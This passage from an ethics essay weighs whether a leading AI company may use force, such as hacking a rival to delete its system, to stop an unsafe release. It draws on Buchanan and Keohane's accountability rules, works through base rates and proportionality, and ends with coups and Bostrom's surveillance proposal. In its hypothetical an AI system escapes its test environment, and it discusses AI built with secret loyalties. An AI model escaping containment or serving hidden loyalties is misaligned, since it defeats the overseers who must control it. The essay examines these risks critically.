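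### Prevention under rules

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2004) argue in *The Preventive Use of Force* that a complete ban on preventive force is too strict. They start from everyone's basic human rights and reason that if force can be justified to stop mass killing that has begun, it might also be justified to prevent it. They think preventive force is acceptable only under institutions that hold governments accountable for their decisions.

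Under their proposal, a state that wanted to use preventive force would first make a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would then present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body judge the action afterwards. The state would face penalties if that body found it had misled others or used too much force. States that had opposed the action would also face penalties if they turned out to be wrong. If the Council blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

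The penalties for false alarms and obstruction are meant to make everyone more honest. They give governments a reason to check their evidence before raising an alarm and to avoid blocking action out of habit. A powerful state might refuse to pay, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it deposit the money in advance, as in the 1981 settlement of the Iran hostage crisis. They also point out that legitimacy can save money. Other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had approved, whereas the United States was paying over 80% of the cost of the war in Iraq.

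Buchanan and Keohane recognise that waiting brings better evidence but also makes action harder. Britain and France had more reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but by then Germany was much harder to stop. In a technology race, a leader may have only a few months to decide whether to act or wait.

*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) objects to the proposal on moral grounds. Banta (2018) also criticizes it, but considers it and a separate proposal by Michael Doyle the two most sophisticated cases for preventive war. In *Striking First* (2008), Doyle would have decision-makers weigh how deadly and how likely a threat is, and whether the response would be legitimate and lawful. Both proposals need a body that the parties trust, and the Security Council may not be one. In a later paper, *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane examine the Council's legitimacy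 and look for ways to supplement it.

### Six months ahead of an unsafe rival

Imagine two AI companies in the same country, A and B, with A six months ahead. When A first built a system as capable as the one B is now finishing, the system broke out of its test environment, and A spent four months fixing the problem. A learns that B will release its system in eight weeks. A believes that B hasn't found the problem and that the release could cause a catastrophe. A could break into B's computers and delete the system.

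#### Is the harm certain enough?

A knows about its own system, which may differ from B's. Suppose one in ten systems at this level is dangerous, and A's method for judging them flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. Out of 100 systems, it would flag nine dangerous ones and 18 safe ones. Even with a fairly good method, A would be wrong about two-thirds of the systems it flagged.

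How much certainty A needs also depends on whether B could undo the release. If customers reach the system only through B's computers, B may be able to switch it off at the first sign of trouble. If B publishes the system for anyone to download, B can't take it back, so waiting for more evidence is much riskier.

A also fails Walzer's first condition, because B doesn't intend to hurt anyone. That condition suits hostile armies better than careless companies. People are sometimes justified in using force against a danger nobody intends, as when a passenger grabs the wheel from a driver who has fainted. But the passenger can see the danger directly, while A has to predict it.

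#### Is force the last resort?

Within eight weeks, A could show B its test results and give it the fix. It could ask independent evaluators to examine B's system, or take its evidence to the government. It could also offer to delay its own next release, so that B would lose less by waiting. A company that attacked B without trying any of this would fail the test, and so would one that kept the fix secret to protect its lead.

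The last-resort condition doesn't require A to try things that have no chance of working. If B had already refused the fix and the government had no power to intervene, asking again would only use up time.

#### Would the force be proportionate?

Let $p$ be the chance that B's system would cause the catastrophe, $s$ the chance that the attack would prevent it, $D$ the harm of the catastrophe, and $K$ the harm the attack would do. The attack reduces expected harm only if

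$$s\,p\,D > K.$$

With a one-in-three chance of catastrophe and an even chance that the attack works, the catastrophe has to be more than six times as bad as the attack to justify it. An even chance may be too high, because B probably has copies of its work. B might restore them within days and then refuse to discuss safety with A again. Deleting the system could also hurt customers who depend on B and lead other companies to start attacking each other, and $K$ has to include both risks.

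If the possible catastrophe is large enough, this test permits almost anything. *Against racing to AGI* calls a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people. If $p$ were only one in a thousand and $s$ one half, the inequality would permit an attack that killed nearly 50,000 people. Hardly anyone would accept that on the basis of one company's guess. So A has to meet the certainty test separately, and can't make up for weak evidence by describing a worse disaster.

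#### Who should judge?

Suppose five developers can each stop B, and each uses a method like A's. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly raises an alarm about a safe system is

$$1-0.8^5 \approx 67\%.$$

If three of the five have to agree, the chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous falls to about 6%. The group would still recognise a dangerous system about 99% of the time, and an alarm would be right about two times in three, up from one in three. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because the developers would share much of the same evidence and their mistakes wouldn't be independent. They would also be B's competitors. Even so, letting each of them act alone is clearly the worst arrangement.

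We can adapt Buchanan and Keohane's rules to the two companies:

| Rule for states | A version for A and B |
|---|---|
| Make a contract with a diverse group beforehand | Developers, governments and outside experts agree on rules before there is a dispute |
| Present evidence to the Security Council | A presents its test results to a regulator, and B replies |
| Let an impartial body review the action afterwards | Investigators examine B's system after the regulator has ordered a delay |
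| Penalise whichever side was wrong | A compensates B for a false alarm, or B pays a fine for hiding a danger |
| Go to another body if the first one blocks action | A appeals to a court |

This process could fit into eight weeks if evaluators already had access to B's system. A regulator would order the delay, so A wouldn't coerce B itself. A would supply evidence and pay if it was wrong.

The case is much harder if A is American and B is Chinese. Both countries can veto action in the Security Council. Buchanan and Keohane cite a comparison of the veto to a fuse, which stops the Council from acting when great powers are in sharp conflict. In an AI race between two permanent members, the veto would block action every time. China would see the alternative, a coalition of democracies, as a court made up of its opponents.

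### Objections to the leader's authority

A has a financial interest in concluding that B's system is dangerous. If B's release slips by three months, A's six-month lead grows to nine, whether or not the system was dangerous. The people at A may sincerely believe in the danger and still misjudge it. Miller notes that no country in climate talks could openly propose to do nothing while every other country acts, and expect the others to find this fair. A leader that restrains its rivals while it continues developing would be proposing much the same thing.

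A company also has no mandate to stop others, because it answers mainly to its owners. Miller raises a similar problem about private aid organisations that intervene in conflicts, since they may answer only to members who chose to join. A government answers to its citizens, but that gives it no authority over people in another country, who can't vote it out.

Rivals also have reason to fear the leader. A's most advanced system is more capable than B's, and B may not be able to inspect it. If fear of an unsafe system justifies A in attacking B, the same rule might justify B in attacking A. Some supporters of an American lead have also made it harder to believe any promise by the leader not to dominate others. Katzke and Futerman point to Amodei's hope that democracies could turn military superiority into an "eternal 1991", a permanent version of the position they held when the Soviet Union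 collapsed.

A leader's ability to dominate also does not imply that its dominance would be good. Mateusz distinguishes these two claims and notes that supporters of racing usually do not argue for the second.

The leading country could also lose its own democracy. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and others, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a few people might need far less cooperation. The systems could be openly loyal to a head of state or a company's chief executive, or have secret loyalties built into them. A small group could also have sole access to the most powerful systems.

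A leader preparing to stop its rivals would create several of the conditions for a coup at home. It would keep its best systems secret, give few people access to them, and make them good at surveillance and cyberattacks. Someone could then use those systems against the leader's own government. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against AI helping with coups, checks for hidden loyalties in AI systems, and sharing access among several institutions. These safeguards would also make it harder to attack a rival secretly, which is a drawback if such attacks are ever justified but gives outsiders some protection against the leader.

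Another objection, which Andrew Critch makes against pivotal acts, is that merely planning to shut rivals down makes them less willing to cooperate.

### What follows if nobody acts

Supporters of restraining others can reply that a leader is also responsible for what it allows. In 1998 President Clinton said in Rwanda that the United States and others "did not do as much as we could have and should have done". If A could easily have stopped a disaster but chose to respect procedure instead, the victims would have a serious complaint. Buchanan and Keohane also take this complaint seriously, so they would penalise states that wrongly block action.

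The reply is a stronger objection to doing nothing than to refusing to use force. A leader that refuses to use force can still issue warnings, share research and show restraint itself. Many people also think it is worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent an equal one. If A attacks by mistake, it harms people who might otherwise have been safe. Singer would give this distinction less weight, but he would still have to count the chance that A is wrong.

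Another reply is that the judge may not exist in time. Governments can take years to agree on a law, and waiting for a mandate, as the critics demand, could let the least careful developer decide what happens to everyone. Supporters might say that if the danger is great enough, A should act and ask for approval afterwards.

The Roman Republic could respond to an emergency by appointing a dictator, who held nearly unlimited power, normally for no more than six months. The dictator didn't appoint himself, and the time limit held only while powerful men respected it. Julius Caesar, for example, became dictator for life in 44 BC.

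A better answer is to get consent early. Buchanan and Keohane discuss a precommitment regime in which a government can authorise others in advance to intervene in its country if certain things happen. AI developers could similarly agree now on which test results would stop a release and who would enforce the decision. A company that signed while it was ahead would still be bound if it fell behind, and no company knows for certain which position it will be in later. That uncertainty makes fair rules easier to accept now than during a crisis. Early consent doesn't solve the problem of a rival that won't sign.

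### Global policing

Nick Bostrom considers a more drastic answer in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself.

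He argues that, at present, no country can reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible act, no institution can reliably make countries cooperate, and people have such varied motives that some would use almost any weapon. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, ordinary policing would fail. If a first strike became safe and decisive, the danger would come from governments instead.

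The remedy depends on how many people can build dangerous AI. If only a handful of developers with huge data centres can, governments might be able to settle the problem among themselves. If it became cheap enough for anyone to build, preventing it might require watching what nearly everyone does. Bostrom describes a system in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials respond when software detects something suspicious. He doesn't recommend building it now. He recognises that it could help a tyrant stay in power, and weighs that risk against the danger of a technology that could destroy civilisation.

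If Bostrom's hypothesis is true, the world may need much stronger institutions, but that doesn't make whoever is ahead the world's police. We would still have to decide who controls those institutions, and a leader with a temporary advantage is a poor candidate because the job might never end.

Miller rejects a "global Leviathan", a world authority with the power to punish disobedient countries, as a solution to climate change. He thinks independent states would resist it, and that they would mostly keep to a fair agreement if they could see others doing the same. Monitoring and trade penalties could deal with some of the remaining violations. This is encouraging for AI, but one careless developer in ten might still cause a catastrophe, whereas a climate agreement keeps most of its benefit if one country in ten fails to cut its emissions as promised. Voluntary agreements therefore work better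 against dangers that add up gradually than against a danger that one party can release alone.

### What each side accepts

Few who want leaders to restrain their rivals think that being ahead is enough to give a leader the authority to do so. Russell wanted a confederation that other countries could join, and Amodei wants a coalition of democracies. People who favor restraining rivals can also accept that force would be wrong if the evidence were weak or an attack were unlikely to succeed. The doubts about American military plans in the 1940s were partly of this kind.

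Their critics can accept that a leader owes more than an ordinary competitor. It should secure its own systems, warn others about dangers it discovers, and share safety methods even with competing companies. Most would also let a lawful government stop a developer inside its borders, and let a state defend itself against an imminent attack.

Supporters and critics of restraining others still disagree about the case in which the evidence is good, every peaceful option has failed, and no legitimate judge can act before the release. Supporters think the leader should then use force. Critics reply that leaders will believe they are in this situation far more often than they are, and that a rule written for the rare true case would also be applied in all the false ones. Both sides have reason to want evaluators and a court in place while the leader still has months to spare, since a leader that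 could get a fair hearing in a week would have little excuse for acting alone.
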